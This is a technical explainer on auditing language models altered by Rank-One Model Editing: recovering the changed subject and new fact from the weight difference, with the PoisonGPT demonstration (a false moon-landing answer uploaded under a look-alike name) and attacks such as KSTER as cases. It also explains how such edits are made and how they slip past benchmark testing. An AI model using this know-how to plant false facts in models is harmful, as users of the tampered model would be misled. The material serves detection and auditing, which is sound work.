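# Recovering the edited subject and new fact from a rank-one weight difference

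## What does a ROME edit change, and what does the auditor hold?

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text, and its behaviour comes from billions of stored numbers called weights. Knowledge editing techniques change a single fact that such a model gives, such as the city where it places the Eiffel Tower, by altering a small part of the weights instead of training the model again. Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, is one of the best known. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, mainly as a tool for studying where a model stores facts. They also warned that somebody could use it to add misinformation to a model.

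Suppose somebody publishes a checkpoint (a file of saved weights) and describes it as a copy of a well-known open model. An auditor subtracts the original model's weights from the checkpoint's and finds that only one matrix differs. A ROME edit leaves this pattern. The auditor wants to know which fact the editor changed, and what the old and new versions are.

In 2023 the company Mithril Security staged a case of this kind, which Huynh and Hardouin describe in *PoisonGPT*. They took GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, and used ROME to change its answer about the first man on the moon. They gave ROME a prompt template ("The {} was"), a subject ("first man who landed on the moon") and a new answer ("Yuri Gagarin"). They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, under the account name EleuterAI, which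 leaves out the "h" in EleutherAI.

Routine testing would probably have missed the change. Huynh and Hardouin ran both models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and the accuracies differed by 0.1%. One benchmark on another topic is thin evidence, but a test set catches a one-fact edit only if it includes a question about that fact. The demonstration did little damage. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the look-alike page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the company publicized the demonstration. Huynh, also quoted in the AI Incident Database, called the demonstration "mostly an educational example with little impact".

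Huynh and Hardouin argued that nobody can check a model's provenance by repeating its training, because hardware randomness changes the resulting weights and retraining usually costs too much. An auditor who holds the original checkpoint does not need to retrain. The tampering started from that public file, so subtracting the original weights from the edited ones isolates the change.

### The matrix that ROME edits

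GPT-J and its relatives are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, the hidden state, which then passes through a stack of layers: 28 in GPT-J, 48 in the older GPT-2 XL. Each layer adds two contributions to the hidden state. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one token at a time and has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. In symbols, with h for the MLP's input at one token:

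k = σ(W_fc γ(h)), and then m = W k

Here γ is a normalisation, W_fc expands the hidden state into a longer vector, σ is the nonlinear function, and W, the down-projection matrix, brings the result back to the hidden state's length. The MLP adds the output m to the hidden state. ROME changes only W.

Since the last step is a plain matrix multiplication, W can be read as a store of keys and values. If the keys k₁, k₂, … have length one and are at right angles to each other, and W is the sum of the products vᵢkᵢᵀ, then multiplying W by k₁ returns exactly v₁, because every other term vanishes. Real keys overlap, so a real W can only satisfy W K ≈ V, where the columns of K are the stored keys and the columns of V are their values. Geva and others had earlier described MLP layers as key–value memories, neuron by neuron, while Meng and colleagues treated the whole input vector as the key. They hypothesized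 that a middle-layer MLP receives a key that encodes a subject, at the last token of the subject's name, and returns a value that carries properties of that subject.

A fact in this literature is a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). An edit keeps s and r and replaces o with a new object o', say Rome. To test a model for the fact, one writes s and r as a prompt, like "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", and looks at what the model predicts next. Because a triple has a direction, "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, as Meng and colleagues note. An auditor who finds one rank-one change should therefore expect one fact about one subject.

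### How ROME makes the edit

**Choosing the layer.** Meng and colleagues picked the layer by causal tracing. They ran a factual prompt through the model, ran it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, and then repeated the noisy run while restoring single internal states from the clean one. A state that brings the right answer back must carry information about the fact. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one hidden state at layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLPs' contributions mattered much more than attention's (6.6 points against 1.6). They made the edits at layer 18, near the middle of the stack.

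**Computing the key.** The key vector k is the input to W at the last token of the subject. This input shifts somewhat with the preceding text, so ROME averages it over random prefixes that the model itself generates. The relation is not used in this step. Meng and colleagues' main text gives 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, while their appendix on implementation gives 20, ten of length 5 and ten of length 10. Leaving out the prefixes lowered their overall score on GPT-2 XL from 89.2 to 86.1. Because k is an average over random prefixes, it is not the key for any single sentence, and even an auditor who knew the subject could reproduce it only approximately.

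**Optimising the target output.** Next ROME looks for a vector v* that would make the model give the new object if the MLP returned it at the subject's last token. The weights stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts the vector. The loss has two terms:

- The first is the negative log-probability of o' after the prompt, averaged over the random prefixes.
- The second penalises any change in the model's predictions for the prompt "{subject} is a", so that the Eiffel Tower remains a tower after it has moved to Rome.

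The optimiser takes at most 20 steps and stops early if the loss falls to 0.05. The relation and the new object affect the edit only at this stage, through v*.

**Inserting the pair.** W currently sends k to the old output W k. The gap between the target and this old output is the residual, r* = v* − W k. ROME needs a matrix that sends k to v* and disturbs everything else as little as possible, which is a least-squares problem with one constraint. Write C for K Kᵀ. If W is already the best fit to the stored pairs, then W C = V Kᵀ. The new matrix Ŵ has to minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵ k = v*, and the method of Lagrange multipliers gives Ŵ C = V Kᵀ + Λ kᵀ for some column vector Λ. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves (Ŵ − W) C = Λ kᵀ. So the weight difference Δ = Ŵ − W equals Λ kᵀC⁻¹, and the requirement Δ k = r* fixes Λ as r* divided by the number kᵀC⁻¹k. The result is ROME's update:

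Δ = r* kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The numerator is a column vector times a row vector and the denominator is a single number, so Δ has rank one. One column and one row therefore describe the whole change, even though the edit generally changes every entry of W a little. This is why working backwards from Δ might be possible.

The derivation assumes that W is the exact least-squares solution for its stored pairs. Training does not produce W that way, so the guarantee of least possible disturbance is an idealisation. An auditor can ignore this, because the algorithm computes the same formula whether or not the assumption holds.

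The auditor will need the matrix C, which helps determine how much an edit affects other tokens. For another token with key q, the edit changes the output by Δq, which equals r* times the number (kᵀC⁻¹q)/(kᵀC⁻¹k). The further this number is from zero, the more the edit spills over onto other subjects. C⁻¹ shrinks the directions in which ordinary keys are large, so overlap between k and q along those directions contributes little to the number.

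Meng and colleagues call C an uncentred covariance, meaning the average of k kᵀ without first subtracting the mean. They estimated it from 100,000 key vectors by running Wikipedia articles through the model and taking the key at every token, not only at subject tokens. The overall scale of C cancels in the update because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. C depends only on the base model, the layer and the text sample, not on the edited fact, so anyone who can run the base model can estimate it again.

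According to *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), the original implementation departs from the formula by mixing two versions of the key in the same equation, one averaged over prefixes and one from the bare prompt. The denominator kᵀC⁻¹k is always positive when both keys are the same, but not necessarily when they differ, and a denominator close to zero makes Δ enormous. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) reports that, for edits that wrecked a model, the highest perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) was about 26,085 with the original code and about 71 when the same key was used throughout. The corrected version in *Rebuilding ROME*, called r-ROME, uses the prefix-averaged key throughout. Δ is a column times a row in both versions, so an auditor cannot tell from its rank which one an editor ran, but an implausibly large Δ suggests the original code.

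A ROME edit to GPT-2 XL took about two seconds on one graphics card. To test the method, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts with paraphrases and neighbouring subjects. On 2,000 of these records in GPT-J, editing made the new object more probable than the old one in 99.9% of cases for the original prompt and 99.1% for paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, where the old answer should survive, it stayed more probable than the new one in 78.9% of cases, against 83.0% before any edit. This drop of about four points is spillover from the edit, but it is too small for anyone to discover the edit by noticing it.

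### The layer is the editor's choice

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give strong reason to think that causal tracing doesn't tell the auditor where to look. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and used ROME to edit each one at nine layers, from the first to the last. They then compared each edit's success with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer. They measured success by the rewrite score, which is the share of the possible gain in the new object's probability that the edit achieves.

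Hase and colleagues found that ROME's average edit success score was 99% at layer 6, its default for GPT-J, and above 96% at every other layer they tested except the last. Tracing results barely predicted edit success, with a slightly negative correlation at layer 6 (−0.13) and correlations near zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Much of that 94.7% presumably reflects the failure at the last layer, since scores at the other layers were similarly high. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers, which would explain why a fact's apparent location matters so little.

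The rewrite score measures only whether the edit works on the prompt used to make it. When Meng and colleagues tested edits at different layers of GPT-2 XL, the edits generalized best to paraphrases around layer 18, so an editor who wants a convincing falsehood still has a reason to choose a middle layer. But an editor who wants to avoid the default layer can do so with little loss in rewrite score. The auditor therefore has to find the edited layer by comparing the two checkpoints matrix by matrix, which is the easiest step of the audit.

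### The auditor's side of the table

| Ingredient of the edit | Where the editor got it | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Base matrix W and its layer | Original checkpoint | Has both; subtraction shows the layer |
| Covariance matrix C | Keys over ordinary text | Estimate it again from the base model |
| Key k | Subject's name after random prefixes | Compute an approximate key for any subject worth trying |
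| Target output v* | Optimisation towards the new object | Cannot rerun it without the prompt and the object |
| Prompt, subject, new object | Editor's own request | Has none of them |

The auditor can also run both models on any text, which will matter later for checking a guess.

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, study an attacker in almost the same position as the auditor. They worry that when a company edits a model to erase private data, such as somebody's phone number, the edit gives an attacker a way to find it. The attacker has the weights before and after the edit, the matrix C, and knowledge of the editing algorithm and its settings. The proposed method, KSTER, searches for the subject first and then the prompt. Sun, Luo and colleagues point out that regulators could use the same procedure to verify that an update makes only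 the corrections its publisher claims. The attacker wants the old object, which the base model still outputs when given the right prompt, while the auditor of a tampered model cares most about the new one.

Sun and colleagues also assume that the attacker has a list of candidate subjects and prompt templates that includes the true ones. They call this reasonable because public trends or knowledge of the domain can narrow the search. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) criticizes a similar assumption in earlier work on detecting edits, calling a ready-made set of possibly edited facts "highly impractical". The moon-landing edit lends some support to this objection. Its subject was the description "first man who landed on the moon", so an auditor who tested every famous astronaut by name would have tested the wrong strings.

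Youssef and colleagues consider a defender who has the edited model but not the original version of the edited matrix, and who doesn't know the prompt, the subject or the objects. Their method, EditScope, is designed to identify the new object from the edited matrix alone. An auditor with both checkpoints has everything this defender has, plus the exact weight difference, and so can use any method that works for the defender.

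The auditor is least sure of which editing method was used. Sun and colleagues assume their attacker knows the method, but someone who passes off a tampered model under a false name has no reason to disclose it. The auditor has to infer it from the weight difference, which is confined to one down-projection matrix and has rank one. Both ROME and r-ROME produce such a difference, but someone could also add a rank-one matrix from another procedure, in which case the row of Δ need not contain any subject's key.

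## What can be computed from the weight difference alone?

Subtracting the base checkpoint from a GPT-J model edited with ROME leaves one nonzero matrix, Δ, with 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns. Because Δ has rank one, its roughly 67 million entries can be written as the product of a column of 4,096 numbers and a row of 16,384. The column comes from the residual r* and the row from the key k, and the auditor can recover most of both before trying any subject names.

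Some implementations store W and others store its transpose, as the usual GPT-2 code does, so the rows of a saved matrix may be the columns of the formula. The two cases can be distinguished by the matrix's shape. In both GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, the key has four times as many entries as the output, so the longer dimension corresponds to the key.

### Splitting the difference into a column and a row

The standard tool for this is the singular value decomposition, or SVD, which writes any matrix M as a sum of rank-one pieces:

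M = g₁u₁w₁ᵀ + g₂u₂w₂ᵀ + …

Every uᵢ and wᵢ has length one, the u's are at right angles to each other, and so are the w's. The numbers gᵢ, the singular values, are positive and run from largest to smallest. (This section uses g and w instead of the usual σ and v, which already have other meanings here.) Multiplying wᵢ by M gives gᵢuᵢ, so each piece links one input direction to one output direction, and M stretches that input by a factor of gᵢ. The rank of M is the number of pieces.

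For a ROME edit the sum has one piece, apart from faint extra ones that come from rounding in the saved weights. Setting the SVD equal to ROME's update gives

Δ = r* kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k) = g u wᵀ

The column u is parallel to r* because every column of Δ is a multiple of r*. The row w is parallel to C⁻¹k because every row of Δ is a multiple of kᵀC⁻¹ and C is symmetric. The singular value is g = ‖r*‖ ‖C⁻¹k‖ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

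If the difference is exactly rank one, the auditor could skip the SVD and copy out any nonzero column and any nonzero row. The SVD uses all 67 million entries, which makes it less sensitive to rounding, and its singular values show whether the difference has rank one.

The column factor u is the value direction up to sign. The row factor w points along C⁻¹k, where k is the edited subject's key. Because C⁻¹ rescales some directions much more than others, w can point well away from k, so comparing w directly with each candidate subject's key may not identify the edited subject.

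Multiplying Δ by C on the right undoes this:

ΔC = r* kᵀC⁻¹C / (kᵀC⁻¹k) = r* kᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The row direction of ΔC is k itself. The KSTER attack of Sun and colleagues starts in the same way: it reads the number of edited facts from the rank of Δ, multiplies by C and takes the SVD of the product. For a ROME edit, the score that it gives a candidate is the absolute value of the cosine between the candidate's key and the recovered row. (The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.)

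The auditor can only estimate C, since the editor may have computed it from different text. If the estimate is Ĉ, the rows of ΔĈ point along ĈC⁻¹k, which is close to k when Ĉ is close to C.

Sun and colleagues tested how accurate the estimate of C has to be. They usually computed C from 100,000 Wikipedia samples, but their attack on MEMIT, ROME's successor for editing many facts at once, worked as well with 100. This held whether the text came from Wikipedia, WikiText or the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They also proved that the recovery tolerates small errors in C. Both results are for MEMIT, not ROME, although ROME's correction is the same multiplication.

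The auditor could also leave Δ unchanged, multiply each candidate's key by C⁻¹ and compare the result with w. Both methods give a perfect match for the right subject when the key and C are exact. When they are approximate, correcting Δ looks safer because it multiplies by the estimated C instead of inverting it. Inversion magnifies the estimate's errors in directions where keys hardly vary, and it is impossible if the sample contains fewer key vectors than a key has entries.

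### A worked example

Take keys and outputs with only two entries, and let

C = diag(4, 1), k = (2, 1), r* = (3, −1)

Ordinary keys are therefore larger along the first axis than along the second. The editor computes C⁻¹k = (0.5, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2. The update is the column (3, −1) times the row (0.5, 1), divided by 2:

Δ = [[0.75, 1.5], [−0.25, −0.5]]

The auditor sees only these four numbers and C. Both columns are multiples of (3, −1), which gives the value direction, and both rows are multiples of (1, 2). Suppose the candidate list holds the edited subject, with key (2, 1), and an unrelated subject, with key (1, 2). The unrelated subject's key has a cosine of 1.0 with the rows, while the edited subject's key has a cosine of (1 × 2 + 2 × 1)/5 = 0.8. An auditor who compared keys directly with the rows would therefore name the wrong subject.

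Multiplying by C multiplies the first column of Δ by 4 and leaves the second as it is:

ΔC = [[3, 1.5], [−1, −0.5]]

Both rows are now multiples of (2, 1), and the scores swap.

| Candidate's key | Cosine with the row of Δ | Cosine with the row of ΔC |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the edited subject | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| (1, 2), an unrelated subject | 1.0 | 0.8 |

If keys were equally large in every direction, C would be a multiple of the identity matrix and the correction would make no difference. In real models, the spread between directions is usually much wider than the factor of four in this example.

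### The missing scale and sign

Even with C known exactly, Δ does not determine k and r* completely. Replacing k with ck and r* with cr*, for any nonzero number c, multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the update by c², so Δ stays the same. In the example, the key (4, 2) with the residual (6, −2) gives the matrix above, and so does the key (−2, −1) with the residual (−3, 1).

The auditor therefore knows the pair (k, r*) up to one shared factor c, which can be negative. For GPT-J the pair contains 20,480 numbers, and the weight difference leaves only c unknown. An SVD routine returns unit vectors u and w with an arbitrary joint sign, because −u and −w give the same product. The candidate score therefore uses the absolute value of the cosine.

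Losing the key's length matters little because cosine similarity ignores length. Losing the sign matters more on the value side, because r* pushes the model towards the new answer and −r* pushes it away.

A known key settles both the scale and the sign. Multiplying it by Δ gives

Δk = r* (kᵀC⁻¹k) / (kᵀC⁻¹k) = r*

Multiplying Δ by k gives the new output minus the old output. The editor imposed this constraint, so it holds exactly and needs no estimate of C. In the example, Δ times (2, 1) is (1.5 + 1.5, −0.5 − 0.5), or (3, −1). The auditor can also compute the target output v* by multiplying the edited matrix by k, and the old output by multiplying the base matrix by k.

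If the auditor multiplies Δ by the wrong key q, the result is r* multiplied by the spillover factor (kᵀC⁻¹q)/(kᵀC⁻¹k). The unrelated subject in the example, with key (1, 2), gives (3.75, −1.25), which is 1.25 r*. This is a larger change than the edited subject's, so a strong response to Δ does not show that a subject is the right one. If the auditor has the right subject but computes its key with different prefixes, the result has the correct direction and a slightly wrong length. The sign is correct as long as kᵀC⁻¹q is positive, which is likely when q and k are both keys for the same subject.

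In some models the auditor can probably determine the sign without any subject. GPT-2 and GPT-J compute keys with the GELU function, which passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and never returns anything below about −0.17, so their keys can have large positive entries but no large negative ones. If the entries of the recovered row that are largest in magnitude are negative, the auditor should flip the sign of both vectors. This doesn't work for Llama 3, because its MLPs form the key by multiplying two vectors entry by entry, so large entries can have either sign.

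### Where the code differs from the formula

Write k_avg for the prefix-averaged key and k_plain for the key from the bare prompt, the two versions that the original ROME program mixes. According to *Rebuilding ROME*, the code computes

Δ = (v* − W k_plain) k_avgᵀC⁻¹ / (k_avgᵀC⁻¹k_plain)

The mismatch does not affect the row direction, which is still k_avgᵀC⁻¹, so multiplying by C gives the averaged key, as it would with the published formula. The denominator is a single number and affects only the scale and possibly the sign.

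The column direction changes because the code computes the residual from the output for k_plain, while the formula uses the output for k_avg. The two residuals differ by W(k_avg − k_plain), which is generally not parallel to either. This shift is probably modest for most subjects. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 3, the hidden states for a given subject were very similar across prompt templates at the first layer MEMIT edits. Whatever its size, the shift does not mislead the auditor, because v* − W k_plain is still a target output minus an old output for the edited subject.

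Besides r-ROME, *Rebuilding ROME* describes p-ROME, which uses k_plain everywhere. The table shows what an auditor recovers from each version.

| Version | Row direction of ΔC | Column direction of Δ | Key that returns the residual exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | k_avg | v* − W k_plain | k_plain |
| r-ROME | k_avg | v* − W k_avg | k_avg |
| p-ROME | k_plain | v* − W k_plain | k_plain |

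For an edit made with the original code, the key that best matches the row (k_avg) differs from the key that returns the residual (k_plain). This partly helps the auditor, because anyone who knows the editing prompt can recompute k_plain exactly, but not k_avg.

Multiplying an original-code Δ by k_avg gives the residual times (k_avgᵀC⁻¹k_avg)/(k_avgᵀC⁻¹k_plain). This factor is usually harmless, but it has the same unreliable denominator as the edit itself, and when that denominator is negative, the recovered residual has the wrong sign. Multiplying Δ by k_avg and k_plain separately is safer. If the two results differ in sign or differ greatly in length, the editor probably ran the original code on a fact it handles badly.

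The size of Δ is a poor guide to how strongly the editor changed the fact. *Rebuilding ROME* compares 5,000 separate CounterFact edits to GPT-J and finds that r-ROME's updates are orders of magnitude smaller than the original code's, although the edits worked about equally well. The new object was more likely than the old one on the editing prompt in 99.92% of cases with the original code, 99.74% with r-ROME and 99.9% with p-ROME. On paraphrases, the figures were 96.29%, 99.09% and 97.04%. An editor could reasonably choose any of the three, so an auditor cannot assume which one produced Δ.

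The sources also differ on what text precedes the subject when ROME computes the key. In the formula of Meng and colleagues, each random prefix comes directly before the subject, while in *Rebuilding ROME* it comes before the whole editing prompt. The two descriptions agree for a template such as "{} is located in", where the subject comes first, because these models read from left to right and nothing after the subject can affect the key. For "The mother tongue of {} is", the second description lets "The mother tongue of" influence the key, so the recovered row would contain a trace of the relation as well as the subject.

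The vector names can be confusing when checking these formulas against code. In EasyEdit, a toolkit that includes ROME, the file *compute u* computes the key-side vector and *compute v* computes the value-side vector, which reverses the usual SVD convention. The code also labels the key-side vector the "right vector" in a comment and the "left vector" in a printed message.

### What the base checkpoint adds

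Without the base checkpoint, the auditor has W + Δ but cannot separate the two. If Δ stretches its input direction much more than W stretches any direction, the first rank-one component in the SVD of the edited matrix should be nearly equal to Δ. Youssef and colleagues tested this on edits from ten relations. They compared each of the leading components with the true update, using the largest cosine between their rows. Their matrix is the transpose of W, so each row holds output values, and the cosines measure how well the value direction survives but not how well the key does. The table gives the averages for the first four components.

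| Piece of the edited matrix | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Third | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Fourth | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.29 |

For GPT-2 XL, the first piece of the SVD is a good substitute for the weight difference. For GPT-J, the update is mostly split between the first two pieces, and Qwen2.5 follows the same pattern with lower values. For Llama 3, no single piece comes close on average, probably because a typical edit is no larger than what the matrix already contains, so the SVD mixes the two. The standard deviation for the first piece in Llama 3 (0.24) is larger than the mean, so results vary a great deal from edit to edit.

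Deleting the first singular component from the edited matrix gives a similar ranking. Youssef and colleagues found that this restored the original model's next token for 87% of edits to GPT-2 XL, 32% for GPT-J and 5% for Llama 3. An auditor with the base checkpoint does not need to guess which component is the edit, because the SVD of Δ has only one component in every model. Subtracting Δ from the edited matrix restores the base matrix.

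Finding the edited layer also becomes harder without the base. Youssef and colleagues measured the average cosine between pairs of rows in a matrix. In the GPT models, more than 80% of the update's rows point the same way, so adding the update raises this average. For GPT-2 XL it rose from about 0.00009 in the original matrix to between 0.0055 and 0.018 after an edit, depending on the relation, which makes the edited layer easy to spot. In Llama 3, about half of the update's rows point one way and half the other, so their effects cancel and the average stays near zero.

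Another test uses the model's behaviour. It deletes between 0 and 15 of a matrix's leading pieces and counts how many different continuations the model then produces for the same unrelated text. Edited matrices averaged 2.46 continuations against 1.37 for unedited ones in GPT-J, and 1.84 against 1.36 in Llama 3. The test works on both kinds of model, but a gap of half a continuation, as in Llama 3, is much weaker evidence than a subtraction that gives zero everywhere except in one matrix.

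The auditor can estimate the covariance matrix C and compute candidates' keys just as well from the edited checkpoint as from the original. The key at a given layer is the input to that layer's W, so an edit to W leaves the keys at that layer unchanged for any given text. Without the base checkpoint, the auditor therefore loses only the exact Δ.

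## How is the edited subject identified?

Multiplying Δ by C gives the auditor the edited subject's key, up to length and sign, but the auditor cannot read the subject's name directly from that vector.

The model computes a key by splitting the subject's name into tokens, turning the tokens into vectors and passing them through several layers before the edited matrix. This takes a fraction of a second, but there is no formula for reversing it. The model's output matrix, which converts a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, can't be applied to a key, because it multiplies vectors of 4,096 numbers and a key has a different length. It probably wouldn't help much anyway, since it scores candidates for the next token, and the subject's name comes earlier in the text.

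The auditor therefore guesses names, computes the key for each one and checks which key matches the recovered row. Sun and colleagues call the rows of the difference a "fingerprint" of the edited subjects, but identifying a subject this way requires a ready-made set of candidates for comparison. They list this requirement as a limitation of KSTER and suggest that future attacks might use gradients to avoid it.

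### KSTER's first stage for one edit

When Δ has rank one, the subject stage of KSTER goes like this:

1. Take the SVD of ΔC, as before, and call its unit row vector k̂.
2. Put a candidate's name into a generic template, which is a sentence chosen without any knowledge of the edit. Sun and colleagues used "The mother tongue of {} is {}" in all their main experiments. The second slot is for the answer.
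3. Run the base model on this text and record q, the input to the edited matrix at the last token of the name.
4. Give the candidate the score |k̂ᵀq| / ‖q‖, which is the absolute cosine between its key and the recovered one.
5. Do the same for every name on the list and report the name with the highest score.

The template doesn't have to make sense for the candidate, so "The mother tongue of the Eiffel Tower" works. Only the template's words before the name, here "The mother tongue of", can affect q.

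The search also takes little compute. Each candidate needs one run of the model, which can stop at the edited layer because later layers don't affect q. The candidates' keys depend on the base model, the layer and the template, but not on the edit, so an auditor who expects to check many copies of one model could compute the keys once and store them. For GPT-J, ten million keys at two bytes per number would take about 330 gigabytes per layer.

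### Why a generic template works

The auditor doesn't know the prompt the editor used, so the method depends on a subject having nearly the same key whatever words come before it. Sun and colleagues call this subject invariance. They checked it in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ten famous people, including Albert Einstein, Ada Lovelace and the actress Danielle Darrieux, and ten templates with quite different openings. Two of the templates begin "Considering their family background and early upbringing, the mother tongue of {}" and "At the end of their life journey, the recorded place of death of {}".

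With every template, more than half of the model's attention went to the subject's own tokens. Earlier words can affect the key at the subject's last token only through attention, so this limits how much the template can change the key. The hidden states for one person were also highly similar across all ten templates. However, the sample was narrow, since every subject was a person and every template asked for a biographical fact.

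*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports independent measurements from a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, made while studying why edits fail when a user asks for the fact in a new form. Using 200 samples from a benchmark for editing several facts about one subject, the researchers compared a subject's keys in a plain statement, a question and an instruction. The average cosine was between 0.88 and 0.92 across these forms, and about 0.04 between different subjects.

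The subject is harder to match when the edit is made at a later layer. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) compares each subject's key in the original editing prompt with its key in a rephrased one, for 500 edits. The average cosine falls steadily from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. Choosing a late layer also has a drawback for the editor, because edits at the higher layers generalize much worse to rephrased prompts in the same experiments. A cosine of 0.50 might still be enough to identify the subject if unrelated subjects stay near 0.04 at that depth, but the 0.04 comes from another model and isn't broken down by layer.

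The match is better than these cosines suggest because ROME averages the editor's key over random prefixes. Suppose each key is the sum of a part that depends only on the subject and a part that depends on the preceding words. Suppose also that the context parts are equally long and orthogonal to the subject part and to each other. If two keys from single prompts have a cosine of 0.8, the squared length of the context part is a quarter of the subject part's. Averaging over 20 prefixes divides that quarter by 20, which removes most of the context from the editor's key. The auditor can also average over 20 prefixes, but this takes 20 times as many model runs.

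| Two single-prompt keys | ROME's average against one template | ROME's average against the auditor's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

Real prefixes probably share some effects of context, such as that of merely having other words in front, and averaging doesn't remove those. But the calculation suggests that an auditor who gets a poor match at a late layer should try averaging before giving up. Averaging helps less against p-ROME, the variant that uses the bare prompt's key, because the editor's key then keeps its full context part. In this model, the match would be 0.89 or 0.69 even with averaging.

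### Results for ROME

Sun and colleagues tested KSTER on GPT-J, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using facts from CounterFact and zsRE, a question-answering dataset. For each ROME run, they picked one of the first 2,000 entries in a dataset at random and edited that fact. The candidate list consisted of the subjects of those 2,000 entries, so it always included the correct subject, and a random guess would be right about once in 2,000 tries. They ran each combination of model and dataset five times.

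The right name came first in every run, which gives a recall of 1.00 for all six combinations.

They also built a baseline that uses only the two models' output probabilities. It fills each candidate into the generic template, measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, and picks the candidate with the largest divergence. The baseline also scored 1.00 in five of the six combinations, and 0.80 (one miss in five) for Qwen2.5 on zsRE.

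The ROME experiment shows that KSTER works, but it gives little evidence that the auditor needs the weights for this step. After a single edit, only one subject's outputs change much, so asking both models about every name is enough to find it. In principle, this baseline is weaker because it depends on the edit disturbing the answer to an unrelated question, such as a person's mother tongue, whereas the row of ΔC contains the key whatever the edit does to the outputs. The difference between the two methods is clear when an editor changes many facts at once.

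The sample is also very small. KSTER succeeded five times out of five for each combination, but if it found the right name only 55% of the time, it would still do that in about one experiment out of 20. The one-sided 95% lower bound on its success rate is therefore 55% for each combination. Pooling all 30 runs raises the bound to about 90% if the runs were independent. They may not have been. If the same five records were used for all three models, the experiment covers only ten different facts, and the bound for those is about 74%.

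An auditor can better estimate the success rate without making any edits. When C is accurate, the recovered row is ROME's averaged key, so success depends only on how the keys are arranged. The auditor could compute a ROME-style averaged key for each of the 2,000 names and check whether the closest of the 2,000 template keys belongs to the same name. This gives 2,000 trials on the same base model, layer and list, and takes 40,000 to 100,000 short model runs, depending on the number of prefixes. These trials don't include errors in C or rounding in the saved weights, but a few real edits could test for those effects.

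### Tests with 100 edits at once

Sun and colleagues ran their robustness tests on batch editors rather than ROME, mostly on MEMIT with 100 edits. Δ then has rank 100, and the recovered rows span a 100-dimensional space instead of a line. KSTER works at the shallowest layer that MEMIT edits, scores each candidate by the share of its key's length that lies inside this space, and returns the top 100 names. Recall is the fraction of the 100 edited subjects that appear in this list. These figures come from five runs, or 500 edited subjects, which is far more data than the ROME figures have.

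These results probably carry over to a single edit, because a wrong name is less likely to match one line than a 100-dimensional space. A random vector with 16,384 entries has about 8% of its length inside a 100-dimensional space and less than 1% along a given line. But ROME may be applied at a different layer from MEMIT's shallowest one, and the stability of the keys varies with depth.

The first test varied the generic template. The table lists the words that come before the name in each template, along with its recall on CounterFact.

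| Words before the name | GPT-J | Llama-3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The mother tongue of" | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| "The US dollar" | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| "The detailed address of" | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| "We know that" | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| (none) | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

On zsRE, recall was 0.98 or 0.99 with every template. Sun and colleagues say that recall always exceeds 0.94 in the test, but GPT-J scores 0.93 with the second template. Recall varies no more between templates than between runs, so the choice of template doesn't seem to matter, even when the name begins the text. The baseline that uses only output probabilities had a recall of 0.53 to 0.88 in the CounterFact tests.

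In the second test, Sun and colleagues expanded the candidate list to ten million entries by adding names from IMDb, the film and television database.

| Dataset and model | 2,000 names | 100,000 names | 10 million names |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, GPT-J | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| CounterFact, Llama-3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| CounterFact, Qwen2.5 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| zsRE, GPT-J | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
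| zsRE, Llama-3 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| zsRE, Qwen2.5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Making the list 5,000 times longer lowered recall by at most three points. This is the most useful result for an auditor who has no idea what the edit was about, because testing every available name does little harm. It also weakens the objection that having a candidate list is unrealistic, at least for edits about people and things with proper names. However, the test is easier than the list's length suggests, because the added names all belong to people, while many subjects in the two datasets are places, companies or bands. A random actor's name is unlikely to be confused with a band's. Ten million names of the same kind as the edited subject would be a harder test.

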